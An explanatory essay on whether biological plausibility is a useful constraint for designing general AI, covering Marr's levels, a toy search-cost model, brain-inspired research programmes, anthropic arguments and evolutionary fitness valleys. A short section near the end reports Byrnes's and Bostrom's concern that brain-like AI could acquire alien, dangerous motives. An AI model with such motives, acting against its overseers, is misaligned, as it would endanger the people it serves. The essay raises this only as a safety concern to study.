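# Whether biological plausibility is a useful constraint for designing general artificial intelligence

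## What it means to hold a machine's design to biology

Biological plausibility is the degree to which an artificial system's design or learning rule is compatible with what neuroscientists know about real nervous systems. It matters most in the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and perform the broad range of cognitive tasks that humans can. As far as anyone knows, evolution has produced general intelligence only in brains, and AI researchers disagree about what follows from that. Some see the brain as the best available plan, while others see it as one solution that evolution happened upon, under pressures and with materials that engineers do not share. In practice, they are arguing over whether biological plausibility should be a constraint that rules out designs or only a hint about where to look.

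Anyone with a fixed budget for building AGI has to decide, if only by default, whether to favor brain-like designs. Most of the field is now scaling up a single family of designs, the transformers described below. Jed McCaleb, who runs the research institute Astera, objects that this concentration risks trapping the field in a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a very different design would be better. Astera has committed more than $1 billion over the coming decade to brain-inspired alternatives, as McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026). Private investors are funding related work. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that wants to train AI with far less data and computing power, raised $1 billion in October 2026 with no product on sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Flourish, another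 company, was reportedly seeking about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when those signals together are strong enough. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects the next, and its strength can change with experience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of these devices can carry out simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces the artificial neural network to that simplification.

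An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The weights stand in for synapses, but the models include very little else from the brain. Etter (2025) points out in *The brain as a blueprint* that they leave out most of the brain's cell types, including hundreds of subtypes of inhibitory neuron.

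Engineers train such a network by gradient descent. They choose a measure of error, compute which direction to move each weight to reduce it, move every weight a small step that way, and repeat this many times. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute these directions, working backwards from the error at the output. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by combining information from its positions in proportions it computes from the content. Transformers underlie today's large language models.

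### Marr's three levels

A machine can resemble a brain in one respect and differ from it in all others. The usual way to separate these respects is to use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing any system that processes information. *Levels of biological plausibility* (Love, 2020) explains the levels using the task of sorting a list of numbers.

The computational level is the problem to be solved, here sorting a list of numbers into ascending order. The algorithmic level is the procedure for solving it. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Quicksort picks one number, splits the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and treats each part the same way. Both return the same sorted list, but for 1,000 numbers bubble sort needs up to about 500,000 comparisons and quicksort about 11,000 on average. The implementational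 level is whatever physically carries out the procedure, such as the transistors of a laptop or a clerk with a thousand slips of paper.

Whether a machine is "like the brain" can't be answered without specifying whether the comparison concerns the problem being solved, the procedure used or the physical makeup. A description at one of these levels narrows the possibilities at the level below but doesn't settle them. Love notes that someone who knows only that a machine sorts can work out which procedure it probably uses by timing it on longer and longer lists. A laptop and a clerk who both use quicksort solve the same problem by the same procedure but have nothing physical in common. Two identical laptops can also solve that problem by different procedures, if one runs bubble sort and the other quicksort.

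### What people mean by "biologically plausible"

In AI, biological plausibility covers at least five demands. The most literal is to copy the brain's pulses and chemistry, which belong to the implementational level. Units in ordinary artificial networks pass each other continuous numbers, whereas most neurons send all-or-nothing pulses. Spiking neural networks copy these pulses, and neuromorphic chips build such features into hardware. An example from chemistry is Dale's principle, which holds that a neuron either excites its targets or inhibits them, whereas artificial units usually do both. Etter reports that networks obeying Dale's principle can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones, but no more efficiently, provided the inhibition centres and rescales the excitatory signals.

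Other researchers mean a brain's anatomy and wiring, which are the regions it contains and the connections between its cells. These are also physical facts, although wiring limits the procedures a network can run. *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* (Downes, 2026) describes a hobbyist's attempt to run the newly released wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's nervous system as software and have it play the video game Pong, which the model did not learn. This is weak evidence because, as Downes remarks, living flies may be unable to learn Pong too. But it illustrates the difference between knowing which cells connect and knowing how those connections change with experience.

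Papers on learning rules use "biologically plausible" in a narrower sense: each synapse should change only in response to signals available at that synapse. This requirement spans Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels, because a learning rule is a procedure but the restriction on it comes from the physical parts. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) lists three criteria: the pathway that carries errors back must not need an exact copy of the forward weights, error signals must be local, and the network must not have to stop acting in order to learn. Textbook backpropagation fails all three. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) also drew its criteria from existing literature, but it lists five and concedes that the notion "is not universally defined".

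Cognitive functions such as memory, attention and planning belong at the higher, algorithmic and computational levels. At these levels, a design is plausible if it divides the work of thinking roughly as people do, whatever its parts. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues for this kind of plausibility. It proposes that machines should have an infant's expectations about physical objects and other people's goals, and should learn by building models of cause and effect. It focuses on infants because an ability present early in life is available for all later learning, and so is more likely to be foundational.

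That argument already relies on the remaining sense, likeness in development and behaviour. A machine might learn from the kind of experience a child has, or it might only perform as people do. Performance belongs to the computational level, and many definitions of AGI hold machines to biology at that level. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for them with the batteries that psychologists use on people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition. They cite Marr for their decision to measure what a system accomplishes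 and ignore how it does so.

A builder can reject brain-like parts and procedures and still measure a system against human cognition, though this standard also has critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way and favours definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Burnell and colleagues concede, more mildly, that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines.

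### Two warnings about the term

Love would drop the phrase "biologically plausible" altogether. Love compares two models of object recognition. One learns by backpropagation and gives the best match to recordings from the brain's visual pathway. The other uses a learning rule based on the branching inputs of real neurons but matches the recordings poorly. Love finds no basis for calling either model more plausible except a preference for one kind of data, and concludes that the phrase, as commonly used, means "fitting the data one values". The proposed alternative is to state which data are being used and compare the models on them.

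Love is addressing scientists who want to explain brains, and an engineer is free to ignore brain recordings entirely. The advice still applies to engineers, because a claim of plausibility is of little use to them unless it specifies a level and a finding. *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing* objects to treating the levels so evenly. It argues that of the procedures that could produce language, neurobiology determines which one the brain actually runs. That seems right about brains, but a machine need not run the same procedure.

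Lake and colleagues warn that claims of biological plausibility usually "rest on rather stylized assumptions about the brain", many of them wrong in detail and most of them about single cells and synapses. Their main example is backpropagation. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that it seems to require information to travel backwards along a neuron's output fibre. Lake and colleagues answer that neuroscientists have found neither a mechanism for backpropagation in the brain nor definitive evidence against one, and they are glad that the objection did not hold back research on the method. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, is their opposite example. It is reputed to be biologically plausible, but the strengthening that physiologists measure fades over days, while learned behaviour can last for weeks or months. Nine years after this warning,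 Etter still described the precise rule by which brains adjust their synapses as unknown.

### Requirement, source and check

The damage a wrong belief about the brain can do depends on how a builder uses it. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 review from DeepMind by Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, favours two uses of biology. The first is as a source of ideas. If neuroscientists found a new kind of computation that was critical to some mental function, it would be an excellent candidate to try in a machine. The second is as a check on ideas that engineers reached by other means. If a known algorithm turns out to operate in the brain, that supports its place in a general intelligence, and may justify more engineering effort even if the algorithm has performed disappointingly. Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement",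 and they look for guidance only at Marr's top two levels.

When researchers use a false belief about biology as a source of ideas, some of their experiments fail. When they use it as a check, they work on the wrong method for a while. When they use it as a requirement, they rule out designs without testing them, so nobody finds out that the belief was false. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, describe a related mistake in neuromorphic engineering, where designers have forced electronics to reproduce idealised neurons and synapses, making the circuits complicated and less efficient. They would keep only those principles of biological intelligence that would hold in any physical material.

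### When a constraint shortens the search

The argument for accepting a biological requirement anyway is that it might save an enormous amount of searching. Hassabis and colleagues assume that very few of the vast number of possible designs would work. A toy model illustrates what the saving depends on.

Suppose a laboratory draws designs at random from a very large pool until it finds a good one. If a fraction *p* of the designs is good, the expected number of trials is 1/*p*. Now let a constraint keep a share *c* of all designs and a share *g* of the good ones. The fraction of good designs in the reduced pool is *p* × *g*/*c*, so the expected number of trials becomes

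(1/*p*) × (*c*/*g*).

If one design in a million is good, finding one takes a million trials on average. A constraint that keeps 1% of all designs (*c*) and 20% of the good ones (*g*) cuts this by a factor of *c*/*g*, or one twentieth, to 50,000 trials. A constraint that keeps 20% of all designs but only 1% of the good ones raises it to 20 million. When *c* equals *g*, the constraint is no better than discarding designs at random. Strictness therefore has no value in itself. Since no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems (the no-free-lunch theorems), a favourable ratio has to come from facts about the problem at hand.

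If a trial inside the constraint also costs *k* times as much as one outside, the total cost is multiplied by *k* × *c*/*g*, and a *k* of 20 cancels the twentyfold saving. For designs that copy the brain's physical details, *k* could well be high. Laydevant and colleagues observe that transformers suit the graphics chips laboratories already own, while a new high-performance chip costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But *k* could also fall below one if brain-like designs needed less training data. The news site The Decoder reports that Flapping Airplanes, which has an obvious interest in the number, puts humans at between a hundred thousand and a million times more data-efficient than today's models.

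A constraint can also exclude the best design. If it keeps only 20% of the good designs, and each is equally likely to be the best, there is an 80% chance of losing the best one, however quickly the search ends. A builder who needs only one working system may accept that risk, but one whose competitors search without the constraint may not.

A constraint that describes the brain correctly cannot exclude it, so at least one good design always remains, although possibly one that nobody can build in silicon. If the constraint instead rests on the stylised assumptions that Lake and colleagues criticise, it could exclude even the brain. The model also leaves out how laboratories choose designs. They rarely draw them at random and mostly modify what succeeded last time, which favours whichever family of designs is already ahead.

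Nobody has measured *c*, *g* or *k* for any serious proposal, and the four main positions in the debate amount to different guesses about them. Those who take the brain as a guide expect a biological constraint to keep a far larger share of the good designs than of the bad. Those who distrust evolved designs expect the reverse, or no difference, because so much in a brain reflects its ancestry and the limits of living tissue. A mathematical school would derive its constraints from a formal account of intelligence and treat the brain as at most one example. Advocates of scale and experiment would not restrict the pool of designs. They would spend their money on computing power and data, and keep whatever works.

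## The case for taking the brain as a guide

The main reason to take the human brain as a guide to building general intelligence is that it is, in the words of Hassabis and colleagues, "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". They expect workable designs to be very rare. A human brain with a body and an upbringing has whatever general intelligence requires, so a search that starts from the brain starts close to at least one design that works.

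George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, are more specific about what a builder should look for in the brain. They begin with the no-free-lunch theorems. A learner can be fast only if it makes assumptions about the problems it will meet (its inductive biases), and the more it assumes, the fewer problems it can handle. For them, building AGI means finding biases strong enough to make learning feasible but weak enough to cover most of what people can do. The brain is proof that such a set of biases exists. They accept that this ties generality to the kinds of problem humans solve well, so the argument is stronger for a builder who wants human-like abilities than for one who would accept a very different mix of strengths.

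The existence proof doesn't show which parts of a brain matter for intelligence. Some of what neuroscientists observe keeps cells alive, some is an accident of ancestry, and some presumably produces intelligence. Hassabis and colleagues keep to Marr's top two levels, unlike the Blue Brain Project, which set out to mimic neural circuits in detail. Other researchers who take the brain as a guide would copy more, or something different. Most of their disagreements are about which features of the brain are essential to intelligence.

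### Starting with animals

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* that the essentials of intelligence are shared by all animals. The 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two founders of modern neural-network research, and prominent neuroscientists. They argue that adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations are already present in the circuits animals use to sense and move, which evolution has been refining for hundreds of millions of years, and that abstract thought is a recent addition that depends on these circuits. If so, neuroscientists can learn much of what matters from mice and rats, and a machine with an animal's physical competence would be most of the way to human-level intelligence.

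Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test" to measure progress. In Turing's test of 1950, a judge reads a conversation and tries to tell the machine from the human. The embodied version compares how a machine and an animal deal with the physical world. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The tests would get harder in roughly the order that the abilities evolved. An artificial animal would first move towards food and away from threats, then combine its senses, find its way back to places it had been, weigh rewards against dangers, and finally handle objects precisely. Worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates would serve as the models. Most of the work would use virtual animals in simulated worlds, and Zador and colleagues ask for a shared computing facility, which they compare to a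 particle accelerator.

In 2022, no machine could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set up the pieces and play. Robots have improved a great deal since then, and as of late 2026 learned models control robots that do useful handling work in factories. But engineers arrange a production line so that little unexpected happens, whereas a beaver has to cope with a river it has never seen. Robots have a growing list of separate skills, but not yet the full repertoire of any one animal species.

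The claim that physical skill has to come first has held up less well. It implies that machines would need an animal's feel for the world before they could reason well. Yet by late 2026 language models could do research-level mathematics, while robots still struggled with physical tasks that a squirrel does easily. A defender can answer that language models learn from text written by people with bodies, and so acquire that feel indirectly. That may be right about where human reasoning comes from, but it undercuts the advice to build physical skill first, because AI developers evidently don't have to follow the order in which evolution produced these abilities.

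### Copying the layout, or a single circuit

Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, treats the brain almost as a constraint rather than a guide, because the stated aim is to narrow the design space until what remains resembles a brain. Yamakawa belongs to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation that has promoted this approach since 2015. Designers first draw up a reference architecture, which combines a map of which groups of neurons send signals to which others with a matching diagram of software components, each with a proposed function. Programmers, who need to know little neuroscience, then build the components, often using machine learning, and connect them as the diagram prescribes.

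The smallest unit on Yamakawa's map is a group of neurons of one type in one place. Yamakawa chose this level of detail because a map of whole organs such as the hippocampus would be too coarse to reproduce behaviour, while simulating the chemistry inside each cell would take too much computing power. In the map's basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, one such group estimates how valuable each action would be. Another group, which releases dopamine, signals how much better or worse events turned out than predicted.

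That example is unusually well understood. Yamakawa concedes that neuroscientists can describe the operating principles of only a few brain regions. For the rest, designers have to propose functions that fit the anatomy, and several may fit the same circuit equally well. To assess plausibility, the Initiative plans to check whether the reference architecture agrees with neuroscience and whether the software follows that architecture. Software could pass both checks and still have the wrong function in many of its components.

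Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, described the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, on the Lex Fridman Podcast as one circuit, repeated many times, that runs the same algorithm whatever the problem. He estimated that it makes up about 75% of the human brain. In his "thousand brains" theory, each cortical column, a small vertical unit of the sheet, learns its own models of objects by tracking where on the object its input comes from. A kind of vote among the columns then determines what object is present. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, is building open-source software on these principles.

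If Hawkins is right, the brain drastically narrows the search, because a builder has to discover only one algorithm and then repeat it. George and colleagues offer some support, pointing out that mammals gained most of their extra abilities by expanding the neocortical sheet rather than by evolving a new kind of circuit for each ability. They also grant that regions of the sheet specialise. Researchers still dispute how much of that specialisation is learned and how much is innate, and the promise of a single algorithm depends on the answer.

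In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) proposes an even more compact core. Overmann observes that at any moment at least 99% of the neurons in a population are silent, and treats the set of active ones as representing a piece of information. A population of 2,000 neurons could represent only 2,000 items if each neuron stood for one item, but about 4 × 10⁴⁷ if each item were a set of 20 active neurons. Learning switches connections on instead of adjusting weights as an ordinary network does, and recall finds the stored set that best matches a partial one. Overmann suggests that the neocortex and the cerebellum both run versions of this procedure.

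Overmann argues that the algorithm's short length, 50 lines of code, strongly suggests biological plausibility, since evolution tends to scale up small, efficient designs. This is weak evidence, because many short programs, such as bubble sort, have nothing to do with brains. The paper's applications include classifying handwritten digits, which ordinary neural networks have done well for decades. By Overmann's own description, a minimal general intelligence is still a research goal.

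An engineer might also copy the constraints on a brain and let the design follow from them. Akarca, in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, cites the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who held that nervous systems economise on material, space and the time signals take to travel. An engineer could apply this by penalising a network for long or numerous connections during training and seeing what layout results. The engineer would then not have to decide in advance which anatomical features matter. But the result would resemble a brain only to the extent that the machine faces the same shortages.

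### Byrnes: copy the learning algorithm and leave the rest

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, proposes that AI designers copy the useful thing a neural circuit does and ignore how the circuit does it. His *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have mapped its wiring and studied it for decades without fully explaining how it works, but a programmer can produce the same steady rhythm with one line of code.

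Byrnes expects such tangles to be common, because evolution exploits any physical effect that happens to help. Adrian Thompson showed something similar in 1996 when he used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit. The circuit performed its task with 37 logic gates, which looked like too few, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. It relied on electrical side effects that no engineer would have planned. Explaining every detail of such a circuit could take a very long time. But Byrnes argues that if a brain circuit helps an animal survive, there must be an intelligible account of what it contributes, and ordinary code can contribute the same.

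In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes contrasts knowing how to train an image-recognition network with fully understanding the brain's equivalent of the trained network. A builder needs only the first kind of knowledge. On this view, the builder needn't copy what a person's brain has learned from experience, since a machine with the right learning algorithm would learn from its own.

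Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, divides the brain by anatomy into two parts. More than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, forms a "learning subsystem" that starts out producing useless signals and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "steering subsystem" of evolved reactions and drives. It supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Because these rewards differ between species, similar learning algorithms can make a squirrel bury nuts and a human seek status.

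This division would explain why the brain processes vision twice. Mice flee from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, their genes can't attach that reaction to it, because the neurons that will represent the shape aren't fixed in advance. The brainstem therefore has its own detector. Byrnes also compares species by the share of the brain taken up by the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the learning-from-scratch cortex and striatum. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The order is suggestive, but six kinds of animal, ranked only roughly by intelligence, are not enough to show that learning from scratch makes some smarter than others.

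A builder who accepted all this would reverse-engineer the learning algorithm and add the few drives that intelligence itself needs. Byrnes suggests curiosity and perhaps a pull towards human speech and activity, either of which might be necessary only early in training. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls the picture a "remarkable synthesis", although its author had proposed a related idea in 2016 and was probably inclined to agree. Many evolutionary psychologists reject the picture because they think much more is built into the cortex. Byrnes describes the belief that researchers already vaguely understand the cortical algorithm as a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

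Zador's group and Byrnes disagree about where to begin. Zador and colleagues would start with worms and flies because they are simple and share the foundations of intelligence. Byrnes thinks human intelligence will be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Any feature of the worm could be a side effect, or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations, whereas human intelligence is a known set of abilities to aim for. George and colleagues side with Byrnes, arguing that taking apart the circuit that makes a frog good at catching flies may reveal a clever trick rather than a general principle. The two camps would fund different research, so the advice to follow the brain is less definite than it sounds.

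### Can anyone read principles off a brain?

All of these programmes depend on someone recognising a principle in neural data. Some neuroscientists doubt that anyone can do this without already having a computational theory. They call the "innocent eye", an observer who can see how the brain works just by looking at it, a myth. Better analysis software doesn't remove the difficulty, since an algorithm finds the kind of structure its designer built it to find.

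The history of neuroscience gives this objection some support. Neuroscientists use information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication engineering, to describe how sensory neurons encode signals efficiently. They took the mathematics of spatial patterns in vision from Fourier analysis, and the mathematics of networks that settle into stored memories from statistical physics. If neuroscientists have to borrow their theories from other fields, neuroscience seems an odd place for engineers to look for theories. Calling the inspiration loose doesn't help much. A very loose resemblance gives an engineer no instructions, and for a closer one somebody needs a theory to choose which details to keep.

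George and colleagues offer a partial reply, which they call triangulation. They look at the brain, the world and computation together, and trust a feature of the brain only if it makes sense from all three angles. For example, the visual cortex handles outlines and surfaces in separate but interacting streams. In the world, an object's shape and its surface appearance can vary separately. A computer model that stores them separately can recombine them and recognise a familiar shape with an unfamiliar surface. George and colleagues built this separation into a vision model, the Recursive Cortical Network. They also require the resulting model to solve real problems, learn from little data and generalise well, because an ingenious person can find a rationale for almost any feature after the fact.

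Triangulation can't leave theory until last. Byrnes accepts this and expects progress from researchers who already know what useful algorithms look like. This leaves the brain a more modest role, close to Hassabis and colleagues' use of it as a check. When no benchmark separates a dozen workable ideas, evidence that brains use one of them is a reason to try that one first. The need for theory is a bigger problem for the whole brain architecture approach, because the functions in its diagram can only be as good as the theories its designers bring. Even Zador and colleagues say that their greatest challenge will be to identify which details of the brain an engineer can ignore.

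### What our own existence shows

Another objection is to the existence proof itself, the common argument that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard and engineers should manage it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that only evolved observers are around to reason this way. Even if intelligence arose on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, all evolved observers would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere.

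How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding that it evolved on Earth has a probability of 1 whether its evolution is easy or hard, and leaves the odds unchanged. Echolocation is different, because observers can exist without it. If it evolves on either 1% or 100% of comparable inhabited planets, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 100. Under the rival self-indication assumption, one's own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. In the example above, that would multiply the odds in favour of easy evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will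 object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that still counts under self-sampling, such as intelligence outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use anyway, and so did crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago. If evolution went from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals several times, the steps can't have been extremely improbable. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which they say evolved only once, or the final step to human abilities.

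The other source is timing. Call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among planets where *n* such steps all succeed within a habitable period *T*, the fraction that finish by time *t* is roughly

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, intelligence arose 80% of the way through that period (*t*/*T* = 0.8). With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of planets that evolve intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With twenty, the figure would be about 1%. Intelligence may still have required a few very unlikely steps, but probably not hundreds, and under the model at most one could have occurred in the six million years since the human line split from the chimpanzees'. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution, but not severely.

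They challenge the inference that because evolution produced intelligence, engineers probably can too. The case for using the brain as a guide assumes only that brains work and that people can study them, and no selection effect casts doubt on either. If anything, the brain becomes a more valuable guide as intelligence becomes harder to find, because an unguided search through a nearly empty space of designs would almost never succeed, and starting from a working example might be the only practical way to find one. But a loose copy would also be riskier. If workable designs are that rare, and no smooth path of improvements leads to them, a builder who leaves out one seemingly minor detail could end up with something that doesn't work at all. Hassabis and colleagues' relaxed attitude to detail makes most sense if good designs are rare but can be reached by gradual improvement.

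### Would a brain-like machine be safer?

Byrnes thinks a machine built like us might care about what we care about, but wouldn't do so automatically. *Two subsystems* attributes compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness to innate drives in the steering subsystem, which programmers could in principle work out and copy. Intelligence doesn't require those drives, since high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them. A programmer with a working learning algorithm could attach any reward to it, such as a rising company bank balance, so Byrnes expects brain-like machines to have alien and dangerous motives unless people work to prevent it. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* adds that the methods that make language models mostly follow instructions depend on imitating human text, and won't carry over to brain-like AGI. Byrnes has called it an open question whether brain-like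 AGI would be better for humanity than other kinds. Bostrom was more negative in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), and objected in particular to designs that borrow some elements from the brain without reproducing it faithfully, because their builders could succeed without understanding what they had made. Bostrom preferred designs worked out mathematically from first principles, but made the same complaint about relying on brute computing power, so the argument gives no reason to prefer scaled-up networks to brain-like ones.

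## The case that evolution's designs are a poor template

People who distrust the brain as a template accept that it works, but they object to copying it because of how it evolved. Natural selection keeps whatever helps organisms reproduce now, given the bodies and materials they already have. An engineer who can start afresh might choose a very different design.

### A search by small steps

Natural selection searches through designs by trial and error. Random changes in DNA, called mutations, make some offspring slightly different from their parents. Variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common, so most later mutations arise in them. Selection can't favour a harmful change just because it would help distant descendants, so every intermediate form has to compete successfully with its contemporaries.

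Biologists picture this as a walk across a fitness landscape, which assigns each genetic variant a fitness (its relative success in leaving offspring). Two possible mutations are enough to show how the walk can stop. The values below come from an example in *Rare events in population genetics* (2010).

| Variant | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 1.000 |
| First mutation only | 0.975 |
| Second mutation only | 0.975 |
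| Both mutations | 1.100 |

Organisms with both mutations would do 10% better than those with neither. But a lineage with only one mutation loses 2.5% of its share each generation, so only about 8% of that share is left after 100 generations. The unmutated variant is therefore a local optimum, separated from the better design by a dip that biologists call a fitness valley.

Populations do sometimes cross valleys. In a small population, the harmful mutation can take over through genetic drift, which is random differences in who reproduces. By the standard formula for organisms with a single copy of each gene, one new mutation of this kind has an 8% chance of taking over a population of 10, about a 1 in 2,900 chance in a population of 100, and about a 1 in 10²³ chance in a population of 1,000.

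In a large population, a lineage with one mutation may produce a double mutant before dying out, which biologists call stochastic tunnelling. *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (2013) finds that drift is the faster way to cross a fitness valley below a threshold population size, and tunnelling is faster above it. A species divided into many nearly isolated groups can cross even faster, because each group can cross independently and only one has to succeed.

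Tunnelling quickly becomes harder as the valley widens. A lineage with a fitness of 0.975 produces about 40 organisms on average before it disappears. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acquiring the missing mutation, one lineage in 250 yields a double mutant. If the better design needed three mutations, with two harmful stages before it, only one lineage in 62,500 would produce it. In humans, where a given letter of DNA mutates roughly once in 100 million births, each extra stage would divide the chance by about 2.5 million.

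Sex and changing conditions can also help a population cross a fitness valley. Recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genes, can unite mutations that arose in different individuals, but it also separates them when a double mutant mates with an ordinary partner. In *Rare events in population genetics*, a little recombination shortens the wait for a crossing, but the wait rises steeply once the recombination rate roughly equals the double mutant's advantage. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) analyses periodically alternating conditions, in which an intermediate form can be unfit on average but still multiply in some phases. For example, if a single mutant's fitness rose to 1.02 for 100 generations, its lineage would grow sevenfold and have seven times as many chances of the second mutation.

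Evolving populations rarely stay stuck at a local optimum permanently. *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* describes a simulated population that stayed at the fifth-best variant until a double mutation let it move to the second-best. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) finds that allowing a single downhill step makes high fitness peaks much easier to reach. Brains have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, so two or three mutations seem unlikely to improve them greatly. The features that may be poor templates are those that evolution could change only by altering many things at once.

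### A nerve that takes the long way round

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a textbook example of such a feature. It connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box, but it runs down into the chest, loops around large arteries near the heart and goes back up the neck. *A monument of inefficiency* (Wedel, 2012) gives the length of the whole path as nearly 5 metres in the largest giraffes, whose necks measure at most 2.4 metres. In *Supersaurus*, a dinosaur with a neck of at least 14 metres, the path probably exceeded 28 metres.

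The recurrent laryngeal nerve forms early in the embryo, before the neck develops, when its detour is trivial. As the neck grows, the heart and its arteries move down into the chest and drag the nerve with them. When giraffes' ancestors evolved longer necks, each small increase stretched the nerve slightly and did little harm. A direct route would require the nerve to form on the other side of the arteries, and no small change to the embryo achieves that. Fewer than 1% of people have a direct nerve on the right side, and only because an artery to the right arm is also out of place. Wedel knows of no four-limbed animal, living or fossil, that has evolved a direct route on both sides.

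Giraffes have partly made up for the delay with thicker, better-insulated nerve fibres that carry signals faster. An engineer who copied a giraffe would copy both the detour and the thicker fibres that compensate for it. Some of the brain's layout may have a similar history. But the nerve still does its job despite being badly routed, and it doesn't show that the brain's learning procedures are equally accidental.

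Engineers can also borrow more freely than evolution, combining ideas from several animals with others that no animal uses. As *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* observes, foxes can't acquire the snake's design for venomous fangs, because each species evolves separately.

### When a better design is credible

One badly routed nerve doesn't show that engineers can generally outdo evolution. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers a way to tell when they plausibly can. It discusses drugs and other means of enhancing human beings, and tests each proposal with an "evolutionary optimality challenge": if this would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved that way?

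Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer to the question of why evolution hasn't already produced a proposed human enhancement. The tradeoffs may have changed, because people now have different resources and face different demands. People may want something other than what helped their ancestors reproduce. Or evolution may have lacked the materials, the time or a viable series of intermediate steps to produce the trait. If nobody can give such an answer, Bostrom and Sandberg suspect a hidden drawback. A good answer removes that suspicion, though the proposal may still fail for other reasons. The challenge applies easily to AI: if a design unlike the brain is a better way to be intelligent, why don't brains work that way?

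The easiest explanation for how a machine could improve on the brain is that engineers face different tradeoffs from those evolution faced. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. Our ancestors often went short of food, and before modern obstetrics a baby's head had to fit through a birth canal narrowed by upright walking. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so a larger brain might well have been useful if it had needed less energy and not made birth harder. A data centre can buy its electricity, and birth doesn't limit its size. A brain also has to grow from a single cell and keep its owner alive as it does, whereas a factory can finish a chip before anyone switches it on. A machine could therefore work better than a brain because it is larger, uses more power or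 has a design that could never have grown by itself.

Evolution selected brains for reproduction rather than problem-solving, which gives engineers more room to improve on its designs. Our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, so people may be more distractible than is ideal for working on a proof. Hunter-gatherers also seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten. A theorem-proving machine doesn't need appetite or vigilance, and *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that an AGI doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or react instinctively to spiders.

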